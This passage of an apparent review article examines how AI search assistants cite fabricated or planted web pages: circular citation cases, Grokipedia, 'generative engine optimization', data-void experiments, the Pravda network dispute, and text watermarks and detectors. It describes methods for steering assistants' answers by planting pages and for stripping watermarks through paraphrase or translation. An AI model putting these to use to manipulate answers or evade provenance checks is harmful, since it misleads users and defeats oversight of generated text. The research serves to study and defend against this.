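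The Verge's headline overstates the case, because the reports show Bing citing coverage of Bard's error but not Bard citing Bing. The article Bing cited also didn't support the claim. It called Bard's answer an obvious mistake, so Bing's error was mainly a misreading of its source. The AI Incident Database's *Bing Chat Response Cited ChatGPT Disinformation Example* records a similar error from a month earlier. A news article had discussed disinformation written by ChatGPT as an example, and Bing cited that example as evidence for the false claim it contained.

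The Verge's reporter found that Bing's answer about Bard had become correct before he finished writing his story. In Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake news* (2023), Sean Endicott, who wrote the article that Bing cited, describes a slower change. Bing stopped answering questions on the subject after about a day, and by the following week it answered correctly. Both accounts could be accurate if different users got different answers.

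The corrected answer still relied on Endicott's article. Bing apparently listed the article twice, once on MSN and once on Windows Central's site, so even a correct answer could seem to have more independent sources than it did.

### The invented "Perspectives" update

In *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Lily Ray describes a case with more than one false page. In September 2025 she asked Perplexity for the latest news on search engine optimization. Its answer described a "Perspective" core update, supposedly a major change Google had just made to how it ranks pages, with an emphasis on "deeper expertise".

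Google had released no such update. Ray was suspicious at once, because Google hadn't named its core updates in years and already used the name "Perspectives" for a search feature. She also would have expected many messages about a real update. Perplexity cited two posts on search-optimization agencies' blogs, and she judged both to be AI-generated.

Ray posted about the error on Twitter, and Perplexity's chief executive alerted his head of search. But when she wrote her article, in April 2026 or later, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode still described the update as real, so the error had lasted at least six months. When Ray questioned a model further, it seemed to detect that the update didn't exist, but only a user who already doubted the update would ask.

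The false answers and Perplexity's two citations are documented, but how the story spread is an inference. Ray's "working theory" is that the false update originated in one AI-generated article, other sites' automated systems copied it, and more sites copied those sites, until the update appeared to have several sources.

The shared name makes a common origin likely, but one blog didn't necessarily copy the other. Both agencies could have asked the same assistant for news and published its answer. A model that had learned about Google's Perspectives feature might also have invented similar updates on separate occasions. The posts' publication dates and any other details they shared would help distinguish these explanations.

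Ray has more direct evidence of copying from a test in January 2026. She published an AI-generated article about another made-up Google update herself, so the origin is certain. Other sites covered it, and she deleted the article after people told her it was circulating through feeds and scrapers (programs that copy web pages automatically).

The same test weakens her argument that search-grounded assistants accept a false claim as fact once enough sources repeat it. Google's AI Overviews repeated her invented update within 24 hours, when by her account no other site had reported it. Copies may help a false claim spread or persist after the original is deleted, but an assistant can repeat it without them.

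Search Engine Journal retells the "Perspectives" case, but Ray is its source, so this isn't independent confirmation. Search Engine Journal attributes the answers to retrieval rather than training. That explanation is convincing for Perplexity's first answer, because it cited the posts, but less certain for the answers months later. By then, newer models could have learned about the update in training, as Ray believes they did. Asking the same models with web search switched off would help distinguish between the two explanations.

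Ray caught the error because she follows Google's updates for a living. Someone new to the subject would have had little reason to doubt an answer with two citations. Reported cases therefore come mostly from subjects that a specialist or a journalist happened to ask about. They show that circular citation occurs and how it works, but not how common it is. Measuring that would require a sample of ordinary questions and a way to trace each cited claim to its origin.

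### A fictional website for a real company

In July 2026 the US news organization ProPublica described a website that briefly made its reporters doubt their investigation. They had spent weeks examining John Calce, a Texas businessman who had tried for years to fund an oil refinery. Shortly before publication, they looked up another company he had registered, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. Its website described a global business with more than 850 employees and room for 28 million barrels of oil. If this was true, the reporters had missed a major company that Calce owned.

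They then checked the details:

- They searched for three of the executives and found no trace of them, and the links to the executives' LinkedIn profiles were dead.
- The Texas phone numbers also appeared in listings for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a medical practice. Nobody could be reached on those numbers or on the ones for the Netherlands, Singapore and China.
- The site's source code contained a leftover message about a missing feature, which told the reader to "request it in your next prompt".
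- The web address dated from the same year and traced back to Hostinger, a company that offers an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.

Google's AI Overviews nevertheless described the company as real. When a reporter searched for an award the site claimed the company had won, the AI Overview listed the company among "recent notable recipients" and praised its "rapid expansion".

This case has only one known false source, so it lacks the chain of copied pages that Ray describes. It becomes circular when a reader tries to check the site. Someone who doubts the award might search for it instead of the company, and Google's answer would look like independent confirmation even though it almost certainly came from the company's own website. The reporters' other checks were more useful because a phone call or a domain record doesn't depend on what the site claims.

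ProPublica documented the site's claims, the dead phone numbers and Google's answers. The site was apparently fictional. The leftover message makes it very likely that AI built it, but this is still an inference. Nobody has established who made the site or why. ProPublica suggests it could have been a test site put online by mistake, or something designed to convince a particular person. There is no evidence that its maker wanted to influence AI assistants.

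Google replied that there may be no high-quality page that matches uncommon searches like these. A query with few reliable pages is called a data void, and any new page can dominate its results. This explains how the site could reach the top, but not why Google generated a confident answer from so little evidence.

Hostinger took the site down after ProPublica contacted it. In a letter to Hostinger dated June 24, a lawyer for Calce's refinery company had demanded that the site stop using the company's office address and said the company had no connection with the site. ProPublica doesn't report when the site was taken down or whether Google's answers changed afterward. The web address was registered in 2026, so the site was online for about seven months at most.

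### Assistants that cite Grokipedia

Assistants also cite Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's chatbot Grok produces the articles. Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Grokipedia had 885,279 articles the day after its launch and that many of them cited Wikipedia. Lawfare later found 5.9 million pages in its site map.

Hart (2026) reports in *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* that most of Grokipedia's articles were direct copies of Wikipedia's at launch. An answer that cites both encyclopedias may therefore have only one source. The copying is easy to establish for some articles because a notice at the bottom acknowledges Wikipedia's license.

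Grok rewrote other articles, and rewriting can introduce new errors. Search Engine Journal gives the example of the entry on the Canadian singer Feist, which said her father died in May 2021 but cited a magazine article from 2017, when he was still alive.

Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* describes a test by *The Guardian* in which GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. The subjects included Iran's political structures and the historian Richard Evans. Gizmodo also got ChatGPT to cite Grokipedia by asking similar questions. These tests confirm that ChatGPT sometimes cites Grokipedia, but a handful of chosen questions isn't enough to estimate how often.

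Hart obtained much larger counts from Ahrefs. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Assistant | Prompts tested | Answers citing Grokipedia | Per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.6 million | 263,000 | about 19,300 |
| Gemini | 9.5 million | 8,600 | about 900 |
| Copilot | 14 million | 7,700 | 550 |
| AI Overviews | 120 million | 567 | about 5 |
| Perplexity | 14 million | 2 | about 0.1 |

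Ahrefs found that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in 1.9% of its answers and the English Wikipedia in about 21%. Another company, Profound, gave Hart a much lower figure for Grokipedia, 0.01% to 0.02% of all ChatGPT citations per day. Profound's figure is lower partly because it is a share of citations, and an answer can have many. But even if every answer had 15 citations, and those that cited Grokipedia did so only once, Ahrefs's figure would equal about 0.13% of citations. The two companies probably tracked different kinds of questions.

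The gap between ChatGPT and AI Overviews may come from how each finds its sources. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* notes that AI Overviews depend heavily on Google's search results, where Grokipedia ranks much lower than Wikipedia on average. ChatGPT cites Wikipedia less than one might expect, but Ahrefs found no similar pattern for Grokipedia.

Jim Yu, who runs the analytics firm BrightEdge, told Hart that AI Overviews usually cite Grokipedia alongside several other sources, while ChatGPT often lists it among its first sources. If the other sources in an AI Overview include the Wikipedia article that Grokipedia copied, readers are more likely to mistake the copy for independent confirmation. ChatGPT's readers are more likely to rely on Grokipedia itself.

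These counts show that assistants cite Grokipedia, but not how often an answer cites it together with Wikipedia, or whether the assistant treats the two as independent support. They also don't show that any particular error, such as the one about Feist's father, passed from Grokipedia into an assistant's answer. Circular citation involving Grokipedia is therefore a plausible inference, but the evidence is less direct than in Ray's case.

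OpenAI told Hart that ChatGPT's citations let users judge the reliability of its sources. A link can alert readers who recognize Grokipedia's name, but it doesn't show whether an article was copied from Wikipedia. Corrections on Grokipedia also depend on Grok, which oversees the editing.

Grokipedia's reach has since shrunk. In *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia*, the marketing firm Stan Ventures estimates that Grokipedia's monthly visits from search fell from 1.16 million in February 2026 to under 210,000 in April, and reports that its visibility in ChatGPT and AI Overviews also declined. Fewer people may now see its errors through an assistant.

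## Pages published to be cited by assistants

Most of the loops in the previous section began by accident, but some publishers write pages specifically so that assistants will cite them. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a blog post that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that never took place. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated his claims within 24 hours, while Claude did not.

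### Why publishers write for assistants

Marketers use the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for writing and placing content so that AI assistants mention or cite it. It resembles search engine optimization, but an assistant shows fewer sources than a page of search results does, so each citation is harder to get and probably worth more.

Cheap generated text changes which pages are worth publishing. Suppose a cited page brings its publisher $20 in sales. An article that costs $200 to write loses money even if an assistant is certain to cite it, but a generated page that costs five cents breaks even if assistants cite one such page in 400. The publisher also doesn't need to guess which questions people will ask, because it can afford a page for every narrow topic, including many that nobody else has covered.

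Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertised this service between January 2025 and March 2026, with entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Most offered to track how often assistants mention a client and to write or rewrite the client's content. Fewer advertised posting across many sites (three according to the paper's text, six according to its table). These are the companies' own claims, and much of the work is ordinary marketing.

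Marketing is hard to separate from information in the "best X" lists that ChatGPT often cites. In the Ahrefs study mentioned earlier, some of these lists came from brands that ranked their own product first. Such a list can still be accurate, and a reader who sees only the link can't tell whether its author wanted to inform buyers, rank well on Google or influence an assistant.

### Three sites with 215,128 "best software" pages

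Sometimes the publisher's purpose is easier to infer. In *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026), Trellner Research asked two Perplexity models for the five best products in each of 380 software categories, from customer management to museum collections. The 760 answers cited 2,055 websites a total of 7,534 times.

Most of those websites were obscure. Of the citations, 59.8% went to sites outside the top 100,000 in Tranco, a public ranking of the most popular sites, and 23.4% went to sites outside the top million. Wikipedia received three citations.

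Three sites with a common design, wifitalents.com, worldmetrics.org and gitnux.org, received 181 citations, 2.4% of the total, across 41 of the 380 categories. Their site maps list 215,128 pages that recommend the best software of some kind. Trellner Research calls these pages machine-generated, and no editorial staff could plausibly have written that many. At the hypothetical five cents each, they would have cost less than $11,000.

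The sites' own descriptions are evidence that the sites were built for assistants. Two of the homepages are titled "Facts & Grounding Page". Grounding is a technical term for basing a model's answer on retrieved documents, and people shopping for software rarely use it.

The sites also appear to have one owner. They share a registrar, a pair of name servers and a page template, and each has a blog of exactly six posts about the related brands. Trellner Research treats this as strong circumstantial evidence, not proof. Common ownership matters because the sites can seem to confirm one another. Two of them rank the same three products first for project estimation software, in the same order.

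Guideflow, a more conventional company that sells interactive product demos, did even better. It received 194 citations across 96 categories, more than the research firm Gartner, although it doesn't compete in any of those categories. The citations went to 96 different posts on its marketing blog, and Trellner Research found nothing deceptive about them. Like the pages from the three linked sites, the posts got into the answers by covering many narrow topics.

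Trellner Research self-published this count, which covers only Perplexity's models, accessed through the API rather than the consumer product. The two models returned exactly 3,767 citations each, with almost identical shares for obscure sites, so they probably drew on much the same search results and aren't independent tests. The count includes every address listed as retrieved, whether or not the page affected the recommendations, and it doesn't show that the recommendations were bad.

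### Invented topics on ten platforms

Experiments with planted pages give better evidence of cause and effect. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University first measured what assistants normally cite. They asked ten platforms, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Doubao, 120 questions in Chinese and English, and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites.

A few sites received a large share of the citations, with each platform's 20 most-cited sites accounting for between 20.5% and 70.8% of its total. On average, about eight of a platform's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. An assistant that treats such a site as reliable as a whole therefore also treats posts by strangers as reliable.

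The team then published pages on three topics and tracked them for a week. The topics were the invented concept described earlier, an invented product, and an opinion on an existing technology debate. The invented concept was by far the most successful.

| Topic | Platforms that cited the pages | Responses citing them, after a platform's first citation | Responses citing them, whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
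| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | about 39% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | about 9% |
| Opinion on an existing debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | about 5% |

The figures in the last column are calculated as if the 1,004 responses were evenly divided among the topics. They are lower because they include platforms that never cited the pages and the days before the other platforms first cited them.

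The invented concept existed only in the team's posts, so a search for its meaning could find either those posts or nothing relevant. Many other pages covered the existing debate, and the planted ones rarely appeared. Even the invented product did poorly, perhaps because the questions were about comparisons and buying advice, which pages about real products could help answer. The team can't isolate the cause because the topic, the amount of competition and the type of question all changed together.

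In a repeat with ten more harmless invented topics, 680 of 2,100 responses (32.4%) cited a planted page, and 28.8% repeated one of its planted details. The results cover the whole week, so the comparable figure for the first concept is 39%, not 62.9%. Results varied widely by topic. Eight platforms cited planted pages on one topic, and none did on another.

These rates are weak evidence of how easily someone could change an assistant's answer about a well-covered subject, such as a common medicine or a popular phone. The researchers write that they "do not claim reliable targeted manipulation of arbitrary answers, rankings, or recommendations". They reported their findings to all ten companies, and six acknowledged them.

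### Data voids

An invented topic is an extreme case of a data void, a term that Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd introduced in research on search engines. A void can also form around breaking news, before reporters have established the facts, or around a phrase that only one group uses. Someone who searches for such a phrase finds mostly that group's pages.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how assistants handle these gaps. They invented 56 claims, such as that small aircraft are always red, and had ChatGPT write one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in three tones (neutral, excited and skeptical), which produced 504 responses.

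The planted page appeared in 156 responses (31%), nearly always as a citation. Pages on a long-established site appeared in 56% of responses, and pages on new sites that Google had indexed appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that were left for search engines to find never appeared. "One page is enough" is therefore true only of pages that a search engine has found.

Text features that earlier GEO research had linked to more citations made no detectable difference. The test could rule out a doubling of the odds but not a smaller effect, partly because only ten of the 56 pages lacked these features. Aggarwal and colleagues, who coined the term GEO, had found that one such feature could more than double a low-ranked page's presence in answers. Wording may matter more when an assistant can choose among several relevant pages than when there is only one.

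Users could do little to protect themselves by asking skeptical questions. The planted page came up for 28% of skeptical questions and 31% of neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But responses that cited or used a planted page expressed some doubt more often when the question was skeptical (41%) than when it was neutral (16%). Across all three question tones, 73% of these responses gave no warning.

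Every question in the experiment included the claim or an invented term from the page, so the experiment only tested what happens after someone has heard the claim. A person who asks a general question about aircraft colors would be unlikely to find the page about red aircraft. Guerra and colleagues did not study how people would come to hear such claims, so 31% isn't an estimate of how many people a real campaign would reach.

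### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known argument about publishing for assistants concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing themselves. The network is accused of spreading falsehoods and targeting AI systems, and both accusations would apply whether or not a model wrote the text.

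The sites have few human readers. One of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to traffic data cited by The Decoder. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic of publishing false claims in bulk so that they enter models' training data or assistants' search results.

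In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, DFRLab, documents another route, through Wikipedia articles that cited the network. DFRLab also found Pravda material in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini that didn't mention the network's links to Russia.

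Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts or its rules for scoring answers. They also argued that its questions were obscure and designed to get around safety filters, and that it had counted some answers that identified a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, with four repetitions in each city.

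Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site, but only four did both. All 34 references came from ten narrow prompts, which NewsGuard or the researchers had based on details that hardly anyone else had covered. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none, though about eight would be expected if the type of prompt made no difference. Alyukov's team concludes that Pravda pages appear when a search finds nothing better, and that users are unlikely to encounter them under normal conditions.

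Although the average was low, the rate differed greatly between chatbots. Almost all the Pravda references came from Copilot, appearing in up to a third of its 104 responses. Answers that didn't endorse the claims could also give the network some credibility. Only one of these answers explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the network's material as one of several "conflicting reports".

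The test also used only 13 prompts. Each produced 32 responses, but repeated answers to one prompt tend to be alike, so the results depend heavily on which claims the researchers chose.

A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation. A network that publishes on thousands of obscure subjects will fill some voids, and it can create new ones by inventing events that no newspaper will report. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. Their results suggest that Pravda hasn't changed chatbots' answers on a broad range of subjects, but don't show that the network isn't trying to, or that it fails where it has no competition. The researchers add that exaggerated reports of success can help such campaigns, because organizers use the reports to justify their budgets.

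### Later measurements

NewsGuard reran its broader test of false news claims in August 2025. The Decoder reports that the ten chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time on average, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as they gained access to live web search. Among the questions they answered, the rate rose from 26% to 35%, so about half of the overall increase came from answering more often. Copilot had stopped citing Pravda's websites by then but cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

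In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine. About 18% of the 300 responses cited a source tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Such sources appeared in 11% of responses to neutral questions and 24% of responses to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

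Three studies from the second half of 2026 used newer models and different kinds of questions:

- Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarizes the results.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, describes a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that pro-Kremlin sites cover and mainstream media don't.
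- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe an automated test of five leading models with 6,000 questions, some based on Kremlin propaganda and some on ordinary news about Ukraine.

| Study | Basis of the questions | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Known Kremlin claims, most of them obscure | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About 17% supported or strengthened the claim |
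| GDI, Claude | Contested claims in data voids | 128 | 70% repeated the claim, and about 20% presented it as true |
| GDI, Mistral | Contested claims in data voids | 128 | 71% repeated the claim, and about 34% presented it as true |
| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with propaganda, even on questions based on it |

The highest figures come from questions that the researchers chose because they lacked reliable coverage. The figures also depend on how each study counts answers. GDI's 70% includes answers that report a Russian claim with a note that nobody has confirmed it, which the study by Alyukov's team would not count as support. Claude added a specific caveat or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers where it repeated one, and Mistral did so in 20%.

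Asking an assistant each question only once is an unreliable way to measure any of these rates. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral sometimes found no evidence of it, sometimes attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry, with or without a caveat, and sometimes presented the claim as fact.

The test by Greene and Shapiro is the best evidence on how often assistants repeat propaganda about Ukraine, because it used more questions and collected more responses than the other studies. They found that assistants repeated propaganda even less often when asked ordinary news questions than when asked questions based on propaganda. When a model presented the Kremlin's view, it questioned that view more than half the time. Some models occasionally cited Pravda sites, but far less often than reliable news organizations. Gemini cited no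 Kremlin-linked sites.

The type of product may matter as much as the model. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

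How often people see planted claims also depends on how often they ask questions that fall into data voids. Researchers outside the companies can't measure this because the companies don't publish logs of users' questions. For each study, researchers have to write their own questions or take them from news and propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues have called on the companies to release aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

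## Marking and detecting machine-written text

If an assistant could identify machine-written pages, it could label them, rank them lower or leave them out. It could identify them from a provenance signal, which is attached to or hidden in content and shows where the content came from, or with a detector that classifies text by its style. In August 2026 EU law began requiring AI companies to mark generated text, but search engines can't yet read most of the marks, and detectors miss many machine-written pages.

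### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choices. A language model writes one token (about three-quarters of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would work equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but in watermarked text a secret key and the few preceding words determine it.

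Google DeepMind published the best-known method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*, in 2024. Google uses it in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. It chooses words by a kind of tournament. With only one round, the steps are:

1. The software combines the key with the preceding words to give every possible next word a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin.
2. It draws two candidate words at random, using the model's normal probabilities.
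3. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0. If both have the same number, chance decides.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance of being the next word, and the watermark draws twice and keeps the word with the higher number. If "overcast" is assigned a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" is chosen unless both draws produce "grey", so its chance rises to 75%. After other preceding words the numbers may be reversed, and its chance falls to 25%. Its chance averages 50% over all possible assignments, so a reader sees no preference for either word. Google DeepMind gave watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

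Anyone with the key can work out the numbers for a finished text and average them. A person chooses words without regard to the key, so human text should average about 0.5. The expected value for a watermarked word is

$$\frac12+\frac14\left(1-\sum_i p_i^2\right)$$

where *p* is the model's probability for each possible word. The part in parentheses is the chance that the two draws differ. For "overcast" and "grey" it is 0.5, which gives an average of 0.625. But after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica". Both draws then produce the same word, the average stays at 0.5, and the watermark leaves no trace. Code and mathematics have many such places.

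The test flags a text if its average is too high to be likely by chance. If every word were a 50/50 choice and the test allowed 1% false positives, it would catch about 89% of 200-word passages but only about a quarter of 50-word ones. The full method strengthens the signal by running several rounds with new numbers each time, but real text has fewer free choices than this example.

### What weakens or removes the mark

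OpenAI released its own watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026. It also uses a key to tilt word choices, but it limits how much of the model's randomness the tilt may use up, so that repeated answers can still differ. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, gives the company's results at a target of 1% false positives. The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, but it did much worse on mathematics.

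Each word's score depends on the key and the words before it, so changing one word also damages the scores of the words that follow. If the key uses the previous four words, one replacement spoils its own score and the next four. Replacing 10% of the words at random leaves all five words intact at 59% of positions (0.9⁵), and replacing 25% leaves them intact at only 24%. OpenAI's tests on 400-token texts showed a similarly steep drop, with detection falling from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words and to 17% when they replaced 25%, according to *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号* (樊, 2026).

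Translation replaces every word, so the original mark disappears. If Claude does the translating, the new text carries Claude's mark, whoever wrote the original. The Next Web (2026) points out that having a second model rewrite the text would probably remove the mark too, so detection mostly works on text from people who weren't trying to hide anything.

The SynthID-Text and textGrain watermarks work when the software picks each word and don't change the model itself, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Developers can build some other watermarks into a model during training, but the EU's final code of practice softened its requirements for this kind of marking.

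Coverage is uneven even among commercial models. Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide, but its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes their sampling settings. OpenAI's plan covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and API customers have to turn on the watermark themselves. A company that produces articles in bulk would probably use the API, so its pages would have no OpenAI watermark unless the company turned it on.

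### Who can read a watermark

Search engines can use a watermark only if they can test for it, and Anthropic and OpenAI currently restrict access to their detectors. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and similar groups, and to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI approves researchers and expert organizations case by case. Neither description mentions search engines. The EU's code of practice allows these restrictions. The law firm PLMJ explains that the code reserves less reliable tools for specialists, and gives watermark detection in free-form text as an example.

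Access to watermark detectors may get easier in 2027. Companies that sign the code have until February 2 of that year to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a standard interface that sends each query to the right company. But checking each page for many watermarks would produce more false positives. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written pages, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag almost 10%. A search engine could reduce these errors by setting stricter thresholds, but it would then miss more watermarked pages.

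A watermark match is more specific than a detector's result based on style. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that a person is far more likely to accidentally write like Claude than to reproduce its watermark. It is hard to say how much more likely, because Anthropic had published no false positive or false negative rates when The Next Web wrote about the watermark in August 2026. A match shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and can't distinguish an article Claude wrote from one it heavily edited.

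### Signed metadata

Images and some other files can carry a signed record of their origin. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that creates or edits a file records what it did, computes a short fingerprint of the file, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate, and if someone has altered the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. A search crawler could run this check on every file it downloads.

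A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the content is true, and it reveals very little about a web article. Under the EU code, free-form text doesn't need signed metadata because it can't carry any. If the kitchenware shop illustrates its article on cooked rice with a picture from Claude, the picture's credential shows that Claude made or processed it, but not who wrote the surrounding text. A newspaper could likewise sign its photographs to help readers confirm where they came from, but the signatures wouldn't prove anything about the story.

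The record is also easy to lose. OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the things that can break it. The news standards body IPTC notes that signatories of the EU code promise to keep existing metadata on files that pass through their AI systems, but many websites where those files end up have made no such promise.

A missing mark is almost no evidence that a person wrote a page. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pages are machine-written and 60 of those have a mark that a crawler can read. Of the 940 pages without one, 240 are machine-written, so finding no mark lowers the chance that a page is machine-written only from 30% to 26%. Voluntary statements of AI use don't make up for missing marks, since Allaham and Diakopoulos found none on the 200 flagged pages they checked.

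### The labeling rules in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. The rule took effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

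A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with the EU AI Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Most other content needs at least two kinds of mark because, as Tech Policy Press notes, no single technique meets the act's requirements for effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. Text needs only one, although editing removes marks from text more easily than from most images. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

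About 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the section for AI providers. Its list doesn't include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, xAI or Perplexity. Companies that offer generative AI in the EU but haven't signed are still subject to the act and have to show that they comply in some other way.

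The act separately requires publishers to put a visible label on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, and publishers don't have to record each review. The rule probably doesn't cover a list of the best scheduling software.

China's labeling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video. AI services must add visible labels to this content and hidden labels to file metadata. In text, the visible label can go at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden labels. However, a service may provide text without the visible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labeling it.

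California's AI Transparency Act applies to large providers of AI-generated images, video and audio, but does not cover text. A 2025 amendment moved its start from January to August 2, 2026. Starting in 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms, including search engines, to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data. These checks could reveal the origin of a picture in an article, but not of the article's text.

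| Rule | Does it cover text? | Can a search crawler read the mark? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, marking by AI companies | Yes, above 200 tokens under the code | Not without the company's detector |
| EU, labels by publishers | Only on matters of public interest, with an exception for reviewed text | Usually, if the label is part of the page |
| China | Yes | Yes, if the publisher keeps the visible label |
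| California | No | Not for text |

China's visible labels are the easiest for a crawler to read, but a publisher can easily delete them. The EU's hidden watermarks are harder to remove by accident, though almost nobody can read them.

### Detectors as filters

A search engine that wants to remove machine-written pages now therefore has to rely mostly on AI-text detectors. Suppose its index has 1,000 pages, of which 300 are machine-written, and the detector misses 30% of those and wrongly flags 1.8% of human pages:

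| | Machine-written | Human-written | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Removed | 210 | 13 | |
| After filtering | 90 | 687 | about 12% |

Of the pages the filter removes, 94% are machine-written, which is good by ordinary standards, but so are 11.6% of the pages it leaves in the index. An assistant reads several pages at once, and if it draws ten at random from the filtered index, the chance that at least one is machine-written is about 71% (1 − 0.884¹⁰), down from 97% before filtering. To get that chance below 10%, the detector would have to miss no more than about 2.4% of machine-written pages.

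Retrievers can also favor machine-written pages. In the NAVER experiment, a synthetic summary was sometimes about twice as likely as a real page to reach the top ten. With the same advantage here, the chance of retrieving at least one machine-written page would be about 90% even after filtering.

A miss rate of 30% is realistic for some kinds of page. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from reported AI sites, and it labeled 30 of them as human outright, so it may have missed about 30%. A lower threshold might not have caught many more, because Pangram's average confidence in those 30 labels was 1, the maximum.

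Combining detectors helps somewhat. Pangram and GPTZero together missed 22% of the articles. If using both also doubled the false positive rate to 3.6%, about 9% of the filtered index would be machine-written, and a random sample of ten pages would include at least one machine-written page 61% of the time.

A detector's miss rate can change when text is edited or when new models come out. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram missed between a few and most of the rewritten abstracts, depending on which model rewrote them, and He and Govindan's method stopped working on Wix sites after Wix changed its website builder. A search engine would need to retest its filter with every major model release. Publishers can also run their drafts through a commercial detector and post only those that pass, so the pages that get through a filter may include many from the publishers who try hardest to evade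 it.

### What search engines do with machine-written pages

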